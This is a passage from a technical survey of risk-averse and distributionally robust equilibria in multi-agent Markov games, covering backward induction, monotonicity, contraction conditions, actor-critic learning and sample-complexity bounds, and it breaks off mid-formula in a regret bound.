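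### Working backwards through a Markov game

In a Markov game with a finite horizon, each state and round has its own payoff tables, but the condition on ε and τ does not depend on the payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues can therefore use the backward calculation for the game with both penalties, solving one matrix game at a time. In each state, no-regret learning among the players and their adversaries finds an RQE for that round's tables. Player i's objective W_i at this RQE, including the noise term, becomes V_i(s, h), which is used in the tables for round h − 1.

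The environment penalty can be any convex penalty, including total variation or an ambiguity set, because it affects only the table entries. This is consistent with McMahan and colleagues' hardness result for uncertain environments, which concerns exact robust Nash equilibria without noise. Here, the opponent penalty and the regulariser make every table solvable, including those that encode a hard game.

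In the two-day hunt with KL penalties, a log-barrier and τ = β = ε = 1, a stocked forest on the last day gives the ordinary stag hunt. Its risk-adjusted value at the RQE is 1.62, and subtracting 1.51 for the noise term leaves 0.11. In an empty forest, all payoffs are zero and the hunters mix evenly, so the value is just the noise term, −1.39. On the first day, a joint stag hunt leaves the forest stocked with nominal probability 0.9. The environment adversary lowers this to 0.67, which makes the future worth −0.19. The first-day table therefore has entries of 3.81 for joint stag, 0.11 for hunting stag alone and 2.11 for hare. At its RQE, the hunters again choose stag about 33% of the time.

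The method solves one matrix game for every state and round, so 1,000 states and 50 rounds require 50,000 games. Each game's payoff table has an entry for every joint action, so with ten players and five actions each, it has almost ten million entries per player. If the solver returns δ-approximate equilibria, no player can gain more than δ by deviating in a single round, because the values are computed from the strategies the solver found. A player who deviates in several of the H rounds can gain up to Hδ in total.

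### The price of changing the game

This method solves a different game from the one the players were given, in the sense that no choice of parameters satisfying the condition can give good approximations to Nash equilibria in every game. If one did, the method would solve a PPAD-hard problem efficiently.

In every row of the table above, the hunters in the stag hunt average less than the 2 that each would get from hunting hare. With τ = 1, an RQE in which both hunters almost always choose stag exists only if ε is below about 0.0065. The original condition requires an ε more than 100 times larger than that, and the weaker one requires an ε almost 40 times larger. At this τ, the theorems therefore don't cover any equilibrium close to the game's best outcome.

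An RQE also gives some probability to every action, even strictly dominated ones. Mazumdar and colleagues criticise coarse correlated equilibria for allowing dominated strategies, and the criticism also applies to RQEs, though less strongly. A dominated action is worse under any distribution the adversary might choose, so a quantal response always gives it a lower probability than the action that dominates it. A coarse correlated equilibrium does not guarantee this, and it also needs a common signal, whereas the players in an RQE randomise independently.

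Zhang and Mazumdar reply to the objection by saying that in practice the game is often fixed while the design of the agents is "under our control", and that reinforcement learning already uses regularisers such as entropy to encourage exploration. This is a reasonable defence if a single designer builds all the agents and wants them to be cautious anyway. Noise is harder to justify after training. A designer could remove it then, but the remaining strategies would usually not be an equilibrium of either game.

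The reply is weaker if a designer controls only one agent. If the other agent has ε_2τ_2 = 0.1, the designer can satisfy the original condition by choosing ε_1τ_1 = 10, but this requires a reliable lower bound on the other agent's noise and caution. Nobody chooses these parameters for people, so whether the theorem applies to them depends on how they play.

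## Stationary equilibria in games without a last round

The backward calculation starts from the last round, and a discounted game that goes on forever has none. In such a game, the players' strategies depend on the value of future play, which depends on their strategies. The two must be consistent in a stationary equilibrium, and calculating backwards from a very distant last round may never produce such an equilibrium.

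Suppose player 1 alone decides in state A and player 2 alone in state B. Each can stay or leave for the other state, and γ is 0.9.

| Choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 |
| Leave A | 0 | 3 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 |
| Leave B | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 always stays in B, player 1 prefers to leave A, for a value of 18 instead of 10. If player 1 always leaves A, player 2 prefers to leave B, for about 14 instead of 10. If player 2 always leaves B, player 1 prefers to stay in A, and if player 1 always stays in A, player 2 prefers to stay in B. The game therefore has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Calculating backward from a last round gives a deterministic choice for each round (unless there is a tie), but these choices keep changing however far away the last round is.

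The players could reach an approximate equilibrium by using such a changing plan and ignoring the distant future, but they would have to keep track of the round and store a separate strategy for each. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) add that practical learning systems usually train stationary policies.

Letting players correlate their strategies does not solve the problem. Only one player acts in each state of this game, so there is nothing to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and Mazumdar cite Daskalakis and colleagues, among others, for the result that even stationary coarse correlated equilibria are intractable to compute in general.

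### Monotone games

For a single agent, the Bellman rule has one fixed point because a change in future values changes today's value by less. A similar argument for games requires an equilibrium that is unique and changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) obtain both properties from monotonicity, a condition Rosen introduced in 1965.

Let z list the strategies of all participants, and let g_k(z) be the gradient of participant k's payoff with respect to k's own strategy. A game is α-strongly monotone if, for any two profiles z and z′,

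Σ_k (z_k − z′_k) · (g_k(z) − g_k(z′)) ≤ −α‖z − z′‖²

where α is positive. With one participant, this says that the payoff is strongly concave. With several, the curvature of each participant's own payoff must also outweigh the way the others' moves change its incentives. The game is strictly monotone if the left side is merely negative whenever z and z′ differ.

A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose z and z′ are two different equilibria. No participant gains by moving from z towards z′, so Σ_k g_k(z) · (z′_k − z_k) ≤ 0, and the same holds with z and z′ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities shows that the left side of the definition of strict monotonicity is at least zero, but the definition requires it to be negative.

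The ordinary stag hunt has three equilibria, so it is not monotone. But Zhang and Mazumdar apply the condition to the larger game in which each player's imagined adversary is a participant. Player i's payoff table R_i enters the sum twice, once through the player and once through the adversary, with opposite signs:

(π_i − π′_i)ᵀ R_i (p_i − p′_i) − (p_i − p′_i)ᵀ R_iᵀ (π_i − π′_i) = 0

Only the regularisers and penalties remain, so whether the larger game is monotone does not depend on the payoffs.

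For the KL penalty and the log-barrier, the test reduces to a quadratic expression for each action. Suppose player 1's probability π of an action changes by a small amount x, and player 2's adversary changes its probability p of the same action by y. The test requires

(ε_1/π²) x² − (1/(τ_2 π)) xy + (1/(τ_2 p)) y² > 0

for all x and y that are not both zero. This holds exactly when p < 4ε_1τ_2. Since p is at most 1, 4ε_1τ_2 > 1 is enough, and exchanging the players gives 4ε_2τ_1 > 1.

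Neither this pair of conditions nor Mazumdar and colleagues' earlier ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1 implies the other. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) cover both by giving each player and its adversary a common weight λ_i in the sum. The payoffs still cancel, and the conditions become

4ε_1τ_2 > λ_2/λ_1 > 1/(4ε_2τ_1).

A suitable ratio of weights exists whenever 16ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 > 1. For example, if ε_1 = 2, ε_2 = 0.1 and both players have τ = 1, both older conditions fail, but any ratio between 2.5 and 8 works.

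Reverse KL with negative entropy passes the same test, but the larger game is then only strictly monotone, because the penalty becomes almost flat in p when the reference probability is close to zero. The RQE is still unique, but no single positive α works for all strategies. KL with negative entropy fails the test when a strategy gives some action a very low probability.

### How far the equilibrium moves

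Strong monotonicity also limits how much an RQE can change. Suppose every payoff changes by at most c, and let m_1 and m_2 be the players' numbers of actions. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) prove that the equilibrium strategies of the players and adversaries together move by at most

2(√m_1 + √m_2) c/α

in Euclidean distance. The proof adds the same two equilibrium inequalities, this time for the old and new payoffs. Strong monotonicity gives a lower bound of α times the squared distance, and the change in the gradients gives an upper bound proportional to the distance itself. Dividing by the distance gives the result.

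Nash equilibria can instead change abruptly when payoffs change slightly. Gonzales and colleagues use a coordination game in which both players get 1 if both choose the first action, k if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. The usual selection rules pick the first action when k is below 1 and the second when k is above 1, so a tiny change in k can reverse both players' strategies. With KL, a log-barrier and ε = τ = 1, the RQE is unique, and raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers each player's probability of choosing the first action only from 0.504 to 0.497.

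This stability lowers the players' payoffs. At k = 1 the two actions are interchangeable, so in a unique equilibrium each player must choose them with equal probability. The players then match only half the time, and their average payoff is 0.5 instead of 1.

In the coordination game, the equilibrium payoff stays continuous when the selected actions switch, because the better match is worth 1 on both sides of k = 1. But in the one-day stag hunt, the payoff can jump. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium whose players would lose more by deviating, which is stag if hare is worth 1.99 and hare if hare is worth 2.01. The selected payoff therefore drops from 4 to 2.01. A Bellman rule based on this selection would turn a small error in future values into a large error in current values.

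Gonzales and colleagues also state a Lipschitz bound for RQE in finite-horizon games, but they assume only that the regulariser and the opponent penalty are strongly convex. This assumption cannot be enough, because hunters who use the logit rule with ε = 0.5 and a KL penalty satisfy it for every positive τ, yet still have three equilibria when τ is small, as they do without a penalty.

### A Bellman rule for both penalties

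Let W*_i(Q(s′, ·)) be player i's objective, including the opponent penalty and the noise term, at the unique RQE of the matrix game in state s′. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) define a rule T that turns one set of payoff tables into another:

(TQ)_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ · inf over P̃ of { Σ_s′ P̃(s′) W*_i(Q(s′, ·)) + (1/β_i) D_env(P̃, P(· | s, a)) }

If TQ = Q, the RQE strategies for these tables form a stationary RQE of the whole game. Zhang and Mazumdar only sketch the argument in 2025, but prove the result in 2026 for the version without the environment penalty. If the opponent's policy and player i's adversary are fixed at the equilibrium, player i faces an ordinary decision process, in which the equilibrium policy is optimal because it is optimal in every state. If player i deviates and the adversary adjusts, player i can do no better than against the fixed adversary, so player i cannot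 gain by deviating. The 2026 paper also proves the converse, that every stationary RQE gives a fixed point of T.

To find out when T is a contraction, suppose two sets of tables differ by at most c. As in the single-agent case, the environment penalty does not enlarge this difference. Nor do player i's own choice and the adversary's response, as long as the opponent's strategy stays fixed. But the opponent's equilibrium strategy also moves, and it is the reference for player i's penalty. If the penalty obeys the triangle inequality, moving the reference from π_-i to π′_-i changes the value by at most D(π_-i, π′_-i). If D is also L-Lipschitz, the bound on how far an equilibrium moves gives a total change of at most

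γ · ( 1 + 2L(√m_1 + √m_2)/α ) · c.

Here D includes the factor 1/τ_i. T is therefore a contraction if

γ < α / ( α + 2L(√m_1 + √m_2) ).

Zhang and Mazumdar state the condition with ≤, but at equality the factor is 1 and the proof no longer gives a contraction. When each player has two actions and α = L = 1, γ must be below about 0.15, so a reward one round from now counts for less than a sixth as much as the same reward today. A tighter bound on the gradients replaces 2(√m_1 + √m_2) with √(2(m_1 + m_2)) and raises the limit to 0.26. The paper's abstract states convergence for all infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games, but the theorem covers only those with heavy discounting.

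The triangle inequality is an even more serious restriction. KL violates it. For two outcomes, the divergence from a probability of 0.5 to one of 0.1 is 0.51, but the divergences from 0.5 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.1 add up to only 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. No symmetric distance that satisfies the triangle inequality can also satisfy the theorem's other assumption, strong monotonicity, which requires D to be strongly convex in p. Strong convexity makes the distance from the midpoint of p and q to either end less than half of D(p, q), so the two distances add up to less than D(p, q), which contradicts the triangle inequality. Total variation, for example, satisfies the triangle inequality but is not strongly convex. The theorem therefore covers no metric in the usual sense, and at most some asymmetric penalties.

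If T is a contraction, the 2025 algorithm moves the tables part of the way towards TQ at each step:

Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηTQ

The step sizes η must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. Zhang and Mazumdar call this Q-learning, but it uses the exact rule T, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and finding an RQE for every state's tables. Because T is exact, there is no sampling noise, so the step sizes don't need to decrease and one can replace Q with TQ each time.

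### A contraction condition for KL

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) keep the case of metric penalties, with weights and an explicit τ. Writing λ_max for the larger weight and τ_min for the smaller τ, they require

γ ≤ τ_min α / ( τ_min α + 2λ_max L(√m_1 + √m_2) ),

where again the inequality should be strict. They also add a condition for KL with a log-barrier that does not need the triangle inequality. With a log-barrier, an equilibrium strategy gives every action a probability of at least ε/(εm + w), where m is the number of actions and w is the largest difference between two entries of the same payoff table. Above this floor, the logarithm in the KL penalty has a bounded slope. With ε_min for the smaller ε and m_max for the larger number of actions, the condition is

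γ · [ 1 + 2λ_max (m_max + w/ε_min)(√m_1 + √m_2) / (τ_min² α) ] < 1.

The square on τ_min appears to be a mistake, because the bound on how far the equilibrium moves contains no τ, and the proof supports only one factor of τ_min. The printed and corrected conditions agree at τ = 1. With two actions per player and ε = τ = w = 1, α is about 1.59, and γ must be below about 0.085. For large τ, the printed condition allows γ close to 1, but with two actions per player the corrected condition limits γ to about 0.15 for any ε and τ.

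That limit is at least partly an artefact of the proof. If ε is very large, the strategies hardly respond to the payoffs, so T should be a contraction for any γ below 1. But the players then randomise almost uniformly. No theorem yet covers a discount factor such as 0.9 with moderately noisy players, and Zhang and Mazumdar's experiments use 0.99. Unlike monotonicity, the contraction condition also depends on the game, through its discount factor and the size of its payoffs (which enters w).

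### A fast actor and a slow critic

Applying T exactly requires solving a matrix game for every state at each step. The 2026 algorithm avoids this by improving the strategies and the tables together. In reinforcement learning, a method of this kind is called actor-critic, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of its value. Each iteration has two steps:

- The actor step moves every player's and adversary's strategy in each state a small distance along its own weighted payoff gradient, using the current tables, and then projects the result back onto the probability distributions.
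- The critic step moves the tables a smaller distance towards the values that the current strategies would produce.

If the tables stayed fixed, monotonicity would make the actor steps converge to the RQE of those tables. Because the tables change slowly, the strategies stay close to the RQE of the current tables, and the critic approximately follows T. Repeating the actor step many times before each critic step would give a risk-averse version of Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning.

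Most actor-critic methods do the opposite and update the critic faster than the actor. This works for a single agent because a gradient step with accurate values improves the policy. In a game, players who each follow their own gradient may make no joint progress, so Zhang and Mazumdar rely on the contraction of T instead.

Their proof tracks two errors. Let u be the distance between the current strategies and the RQE of the current tables, and v the largest error in the tables. If a and b are the rescaled critic and actor step sizes, one iteration gives

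new u ≤ (1 + C_1 a)(1 − b) u + C_2 a v

new v ≤ (1 − a) v + C_3 a (1 − b) u

for some constants C_1, C_2 and C_3. Each error feeds the other, but only in proportion to the small step a. If b is at least (½ + C_1 + 2C_2C_3)a, the combined error u + 2C_2v shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − a/2 in each iteration. With constant step sizes, the strategies therefore converge to the stationary RQE at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that T is a contraction and that the penalty and regulariser are smooth, which for KL and the log-barrier again requires a floor under every probability.

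### Learning the tables from play

A second version replaces the known transition probabilities with transitions observed during play. Before each critic step, the players generate K transitions, using either their current strategies or a fixed exploratory policy. The critic then updates only the table entries for the states and joint actions that occurred. The adversaries never act in the environment and require no extra data, because the algorithm calculates their effect from the tables.

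Let d be the product of the lowest long-run frequency of any state and the lowest probability of any joint action under the sampling policy. The proof requires both numbers to be positive and play to forget its starting state at a geometric rate. If η is the critic's constant step size and γ_0 < 1 is the contraction factor of T, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium strategies after t updates is at most

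D_3 · ( 1 − (1 − γ_0)dη/2 )^t + D_4 η

for constants D_3 and D_4. The first term vanishes over time. The second is the effect of sampling noise and can be reduced only by choosing a smaller step size. If the step sizes instead decrease in proportion to 1/t, the whole bound tends to zero, but only like a power of 1/t.

The guaranteed rate is slow. Suppose the rarest state occurs 20% of the time, the rarest joint action has probability 0.1, γ_0 is 0.5 and η is 0.01. Then d is 0.02, and the first term takes about 46,000 updates to fall to a tenth of its initial size. The theorem also requires at least about 450 transitions per update, or roughly 20 million in total. These are upper bounds from a worst-case proof, so actual learning may be much faster. Each player must also know the other's current strategy, and Zhang and Mazumdar leave learning without this information to future work.

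Zhang and Mazumdar expect their 2026 results to extend to the environment penalty. This is reasonable for the contraction, because the penalty does not enlarge differences between tables, but learning from samples is harder. The 2026 convergence proof needs the value calculated from one observed next state to be correct on average, and with an environment penalty it is not. If the next state is again worth 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, single observations average 4, but the correct value with a KL penalty and β = 0.5 is 2.65. The critic would learn the risk-neutral value, and more observations would not correct it. Zhang, Hu and Li's estimate for single agents avoids this bias, but the convergence proof does not cover it.

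## Learning a robust equilibrium from samples

The backward calculation requires the nominal transition probabilities for every state and joint action. If players have to estimate these probabilities, the number of samples they need depends on how they collect data, the penalty or ambiguity set, and the kind of equilibrium they want.

### Simulators, records and live play

A simulator, or generative model, lets the learner choose any state, round and joint action and draw next states from the nominal probabilities any number of times. Offline data are a fixed record of earlier play. In online play, each episode begins at the start of the game, and the learner sees only the states and joint actions that the players reach. In all three settings the samples come from the nominal environment, so the learner never observes the worst case and has to calculate it.

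If the players have m_1, …, m_n actions, there are M = m_1 × … × m_n joint actions. In the earlier example of ten players with five actions each, M is almost ten million, although the action counts add up to only 50. A method that samples every joint action separately needs a number of samples that grows with M, and therefore exponentially with the number of players. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency.

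In ordinary Markov games, players can learn without estimating a value for every joint action. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traces this approach to an algorithm called V-learning, in which each player runs a separate no-regret learner over their own actions. Whenever the players act, each can use the next state to form an unbiased estimate of their own action's value against the others' current strategies. The players arrive at a coarse correlated equilibrium, but learning a Nash equilibrium can still take exponentially many samples in the number of players, even without robustness.

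### A simulator bound for the game with both penalties

Mazumdar and colleagues give a sample-size theorem for risk-averse Markov games. The learner draws N next states for every state, joint action and round, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model, and runs the backward calculation on this estimated game. The accuracy δ is the most a player can gain by changing strategy in one round, and f is the probability that the guarantee fails.

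Suppose the estimated transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most l in ℓ1 distance. If the environment penalty is L-Lipschitz in its reference, each round of the backward calculation adds an error of at most L·l. These errors only add up, so after H rounds the estimated value of any fixed policy is off by at most H·L·l.

The computed policy is an exact RQE of the estimated game, so no player can gain by deviating there. In the true game, a player can gain at most twice the error, 2HLl. A standard inequality for observed frequencies shows that, with probability at least 1 − f, every l is at most the square root of 14·S·log(2SHM/f)/N, where S is the number of states. Since twice the square root of 14 is less than 8,

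gain ≤ 8HL · √( S log(2SHM/f) / N ).

Setting the right side to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ 64 H² L² S log(2SHM/f) / δ²

for each state, joint action and round, or N·S·M·H samples in total.

The printed theorem differs from this result. It has N on both sides of the inequality and uses δ for both the accuracy and the failure probability, so the accuracy appears only inside a logarithm. Its total also omits the factor H, and this omission is correct only if the transition probabilities are the same in every round and the learner can reuse the samples. For a game with 10 rounds, 100 states, two players with five actions each, L = 1 and δ = f = 0.05, the printed inequality requires about 200 samples for each state, joint action and round, whereas the appendix supports a requirement of about 3.5 billion.

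Even a loose accuracy requires many samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward in this game is at most 10. An accuracy of 1 then takes about 8.8 million samples per state, joint action and round, or 220 billion altogether. With ten players instead of two, the number of samples exceeds 10¹⁷, so this result is still subject to the curse.

The Lipschitz condition excludes the KL penalty. Mazumdar and colleagues remark that similar guarantees hold for φ-divergences but do not prove them. For KL, one can bound the change in the risk-adjusted value instead of the change in the penalty. If no two next-state values differ by more than B, the entropic formula shows that L can be replaced by

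( exp(βB) − 1 ) / (2β).

With β = 0.5 and B = 5, this is 11.2. A total variation penalty with the same β has L = 1, so the bound for KL requires about 125 times as many samples. Zhang, Hu and Li's bound for a single agent has similar exponential growth.

### Why the usual remedy fails for ambiguity sets

V-learning works because an ordinary expected value is linear in the transition probabilities, but a worst-case value usually is not. Wang illustrates this with two equally likely joint actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. Suppose which action occurs depends on whether a partner joins in, and the player guards against every transition distribution within a total variation ball of radius ½ around each original. The worst-case values are ½ and 0, which average ¼. If the player averages the two transitions before applying the ball, the worst-case value is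 0.

One observed next state is therefore not enough, as in the actor-critic method with an environment penalty. The average of any number a player calculates from it is linear in the transition probabilities, so it cannot be correct in all three cases. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the transition probabilities for each joint action, which brings back the factor M.

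Two other approaches change the ambiguity set. Jiao and Li (2024) use contamination sets, in which the adversary replaces a fixed fraction θ of the nominal distribution with any distribution. The worst-case value is (1 − θ) times the ordinary average plus θ times the lowest value of any state, which is linear in the nominal probabilities. Shi, Gai and colleagues average the transitions before placing the ball around them, so the order no longer matters, but this changes the game the players are solving.

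A total variation penalty on the environment is linear too. The adversary moves probability only to the state with the lowest value V_min, and only when the saving exceeds the price 1/β, which gives

inf over P̃ of { P̃V + (1/β) TV(P̃, P) } = Σ_s′ P(s′) · min{ V(s′), V_min + 1/β }.

This is the ordinary average of a capped value. In Wang's example with 1/β = ½, it equals ¼ in either order. A player who knows the next round's values can therefore obtain an unbiased estimate from one next state. For a ball of radius σ, the corresponding formula is

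max over α ≥ 0 of { Σ_s′ P(s′) · min{ V(s′), V_min + α } − σα }.

The multiplier α now depends on the transition probabilities, which makes the result nonlinear. Penalties and balls therefore differ in how hard they are to learn as well as in the behaviour they produce.

### One batch of samples for all players

Wang's November 2026 paper keeps the standard total variation ball around the transition for each joint action and still removes the factor M. It assumes a simulator and known rewards, and aims for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium.

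The algorithm works backwards. In the last round, the players face a known reward game, and the algorithm computes a coarse correlated equilibrium without any samples. In each earlier round and state, the values of the next round are fixed, and the players repeatedly play the resulting one-shot game:

1. Each player draws an action from their current mixed strategy.
2. The simulator draws n next states for the resulting joint action only.
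3. Each player computes the worst-case value of the observed frequencies, using their own radius and their own values for the next states.
4. Each player updates the weight of the action they have just played. The update divides the loss by slightly more than the probability of playing that action, which compensates for actions that the player rarely tries.

After many repetitions, the algorithm stores the whole sequence of mixed strategies as the policy for that state. It then uses the average payoffs as the values for the preceding round.

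A batch still gives a biased estimate. Suppose the next state is worth 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and the radius is also 0.2. The adversary can reduce the good state's probability to 0, so the true worst-case value is 0. In a batch of ten, the estimate is positive when the good state appears three or more times and is never negative, so it averages about 0.24. With a batch of 1,000, the average falls to about 0.025.

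Wang proves that the bias is at most B/(2√n), where B is the difference between the highest and lowest next-state values. For any threshold above the lowest value, the adversary subtracts σ from the probability that the next-state value exceeds the threshold, or reduces that probability to zero if it is smaller than σ. The observed frequency of exceeding a threshold differs from the true probability by at most 1/(2√n) on average, and integrating this error over all thresholds gives the bound. The bound does not depend on the number of states because the learner never has to estimate the whole distribution accurately.

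All players learn from the same batch. The action a player has just drawn is independent of the other players' actions and the simulator's draws, so the usual analysis of learning from one's own payoffs applies to each player.

For an accuracy δ of at most 1, the total number of samples grows as

S · m_max · H⁵ · H_σ⁴ / δ⁴,

apart from constants and logarithms. Here m_max is the largest number of actions of any player, and H_σ is the smaller of H and 1/σ, with σ the smallest radius. The number of players enters only through a logarithm. A larger radius makes learning easier, because the adversary can always send a fraction σ of the probability to the worst state. This shrinks the differences between values by a factor of 1 − σ per round, so they never exceed 1/σ.

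Removing the dependence on M increases the number of samples needed in other respects. The algorithm needs about 1/δ² repetitions, each with a batch of about 1/δ² samples, so the total grows as 1/δ⁴, whereas the total for the method of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues grows only as 1/δ². Wang calculates that the new bound is smaller once M/m_max exceeds H²H_σ³/δ². With five actions per player, 10 rounds and a radius of 0.2, that requires at least seven players at δ = 1 and ten at δ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constants are large, so the theorem is mainly about how the number of samples grows. For ten players, 100 states, δ = 1 and f = 0.05, the algorithm's formulas give about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples.

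It is unclear whether a sample complexity that scales as 1/δ² is possible for a positive radius without the factor M. A lower bound by Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues does not rule it out, and it does not cover learners that choose their samples adaptively, as this algorithm does. When every radius is zero, one next state per repetition is enough, and the sample complexity falls to S·m_max·H⁵/δ². The proof of this case relies on the estimate being unbiased, so it appears to extend to a total variation penalty of any strength, but the question remains open for KL and χ² balls.

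The result is still a correlated policy. The players play it using a common device, which draws one of the stored repetitions at random without revealing which. Each player then draws an action from their own strategy for that repetition. The theorem also leaves out the opponent penalty.

### States that the nominal environment does not visit

A simulator can be started in any state, but online players can only sample the states they reach. Suppose the first round always leads to a state worth 1. The game also has another state, a cave, that no action reaches in the nominal environment. In the cave, one of two actions is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0. An adversary with a total variation ball of radius 0.2 sends 20% of the probability to the cave, so the first round is worth 0.9 if the player would choose the better action there and 0.8 otherwise. The player never sees the cave, so they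 cannot learn which action is better, however many episodes they play.

Researchers usually measure online learning by regret, which is the largest gain any player could have made in each episode by deviating from the current policy, summed over K episodes. If regret grows like √K, the average gain per episode tends to zero. In the cave example, a learner loses at least 0.05 per episode on average across the two possible locations of the good action, so regret grows in proportion to K.

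*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* therefore allows only next states that have positive nominal probability. KL and χ² sets satisfy this condition automatically, but total variation sets need it as an extra assumption. Wang also mentions an alternative that Lu and colleagues (2024) found for single agents, which is to assume that the lowest value is zero. The adversary always moves probability to the worst state, so a learner who already knows that state's value does not have to visit it.

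Rare states cause a milder version of the problem. A KL ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary raise the probability of a state from 1% to 22%. An error in that state's value then has 22 times as much weight in the worst case as in the data.

Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, explicitly bound this ratio by assuming that the worst-case frequency of any state and joint action is at most C times its frequency in past data. Playing only the current pair of policies may never show what happens after a deviation, so their algorithm occasionally lets one player switch to a best response. If C and related constants stay bounded however rarely it switches, the regret over K episodes can grow like √K. If the necessary coverage comes only from these switches, they have to be more frequent, and the rate worsens to K^(2/3). Over a million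 episodes, these rates correspond to average regret per episode proportional to 0.001 and 0.01.

The game in this paper has a single adversary, who sides with player 2, so it remains zero-sum, as it would not with separate adversaries. Its regret is the minimax value minus the value the two players achieve. When player 2 plays badly in an episode, this difference becomes negative and can cancel a loss in another episode. As Zhou and Wei point out, low regret of this kind does not show that the players have found an equilibrium.

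Offline learners face the same coverage problem but cannot collect better data. Verifying an equilibrium requires data on what happens when each player deviates alone. If the equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt hare, the data must include cases where both hunt hare and cases where each hunts stag alone, but need not include any where both hunt stag. With ten players and five actions each, verifying a pure equilibrium in one state requires data on 41 joint actions instead of almost ten million. In a robust game, the data must also cover states that become more likely in the worst case. Wang reports that Li and colleagues (2025) obtain a bound for robust Nash equilibria that grows with the sum of the players' action counts, multiplied by a coefficient C that accounts for gaps in coverage. Since C is defined over joint actions, it can be large when the equilibrium is mixed.

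### Which results escape the curse

There are three other online results. Ma and colleagues (2023) extend V-learning to sets around each joint action, and the number of samples they need depends only on m_max. But their method requires an accurate estimate of the worst case and very small sets. According to *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, the radius of these sets may be at most the larger of δ/(SH²) and p_min/H, where p_min is a lower bound on how often play visits each state. With 100 states, 10 rounds, δ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01, this limit is 0.001. Farhat and colleagues (2026) allow larger sets, but their regret grows with M. Zheng and Lin (2026) describe each state and joint action by d features and assume that transitions are linear in them, so their bound depends on d instead of S and M.

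*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* replaces the linear features with any suitable class of functions, such as neural networks. In each episode, its algorithm estimates the robust values of every combination of deterministic policies and lowers the estimate if it fits past data poorly. It then finds an equilibrium of a large one-shot game in which each player chooses a whole policy, and plays that equilibrium for one episode. The regret bound contains neither S nor M, but it contains a coefficient d_c, which measures how wrong a value estimate can be even when it fits the nominal data. This coefficient can be large if the worst case depends on rarely visited states. The method is also impractical to run as written, because even with two actions, ten states and five rounds, each player has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies.

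The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For Jiao and Li, θ replaces σ in H_σ. The first four rates are in simulator samples.

| Work | Data | Ambiguity set | Equilibrium | Rate | Avoids M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | Simulator | Total variation, per joint action | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | S H³ H_σ M/δ² | No |
| Jiao and Li | Simulator | Contamination, per joint action | Coarse correlated | S H³ H_σ Σm_i/δ² | Yes |
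| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Simulator | Total variation, around the averaged transition | Coarse correlated | S H⁶ H_σ Σm_i/δ⁴ | Yes |
| Wang | Simulator | Total variation, per joint action | Coarse correlated | S H⁵ H_σ⁴ m_max/δ⁴ | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Offline | Total variation, per joint action | Nash | Grows with C·Σm_i | If C is small |
| Ma and colleagues | Online | Very small sets, per joint action | Correlated, history-dependent | Grows with m_max | Under strong conditions |
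| Farhat and colleagues | Online | Total variation or KL | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | Regret grows with M | No |
| Zheng and Lin | Online | Total variation, linear features | Coarse correlated | H³ H_σ² d²/δ² samples | If d is small |
| *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* | Online | Total variation, χ² or KL | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | Regret grows like √K | If d_c and the function class are small |
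| Zhou and Wei | Online, zero-sum | φ-divergence, one shared adversary | None certified | Regret between √K and K^(2/3) | If coverage is good and the function class is small |

Wang knows of no earlier result that avoids M in the standard model for every radius and without coverage assumptions, and the rest of the table is consistent with this. The three results that avoid M unconditionally all require a simulator and reach only coarse correlated equilibria.

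An online method for coarse correlated equilibria might still avoid the curse, although *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* describes it as inherent in online robust learning. The lower bound of Farhat and colleagues, which grows like √(KM), does not rule out such a method because, as Wang explains, the bound concerns Nash equilibria, where exponential growth is expected even in ordinary games.

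### Optimistic learning with linear features

Gonzales and colleagues study online learning with both penalties and bounded rationality. Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, also uses features, which are d numbers that a known function φ(s, a) assigns to each state and joint action. The rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. In an ordinary game, every Q-function is then linear in them too, so a learner needs only d weights per player and round, even with infinitely many states.

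Each episode has four steps:

1. Starting from the last round, the algorithm fits the weights w to all past data by regularised least squares. The target for each past transition is the reward plus an estimate of the risk-adjusted value of the next state.
2. It adds a bonus to the fitted value and caps the result at B, the largest possible value: Q = min{ w·φ + b√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), B }. The matrix Λ sums the products φφᵀ over past data, so the bonus is large for combinations of features that the players have seldom tried.
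3. In each state that it needs, it computes an approximate RQE of the resulting payoff tables.
4. The players follow these strategies for one episode and record what happens.

The bonus makes poorly understood actions look attractive, so the players try them and either find that they are good or collect data that lower the actions' estimated value. This approach is called optimism.

The regret bound is

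reg(K) ≤ Õ( L_env B √(K d³ H³) ) + K H ( ε_env + L_env(ε_pol + ε_eq) ),

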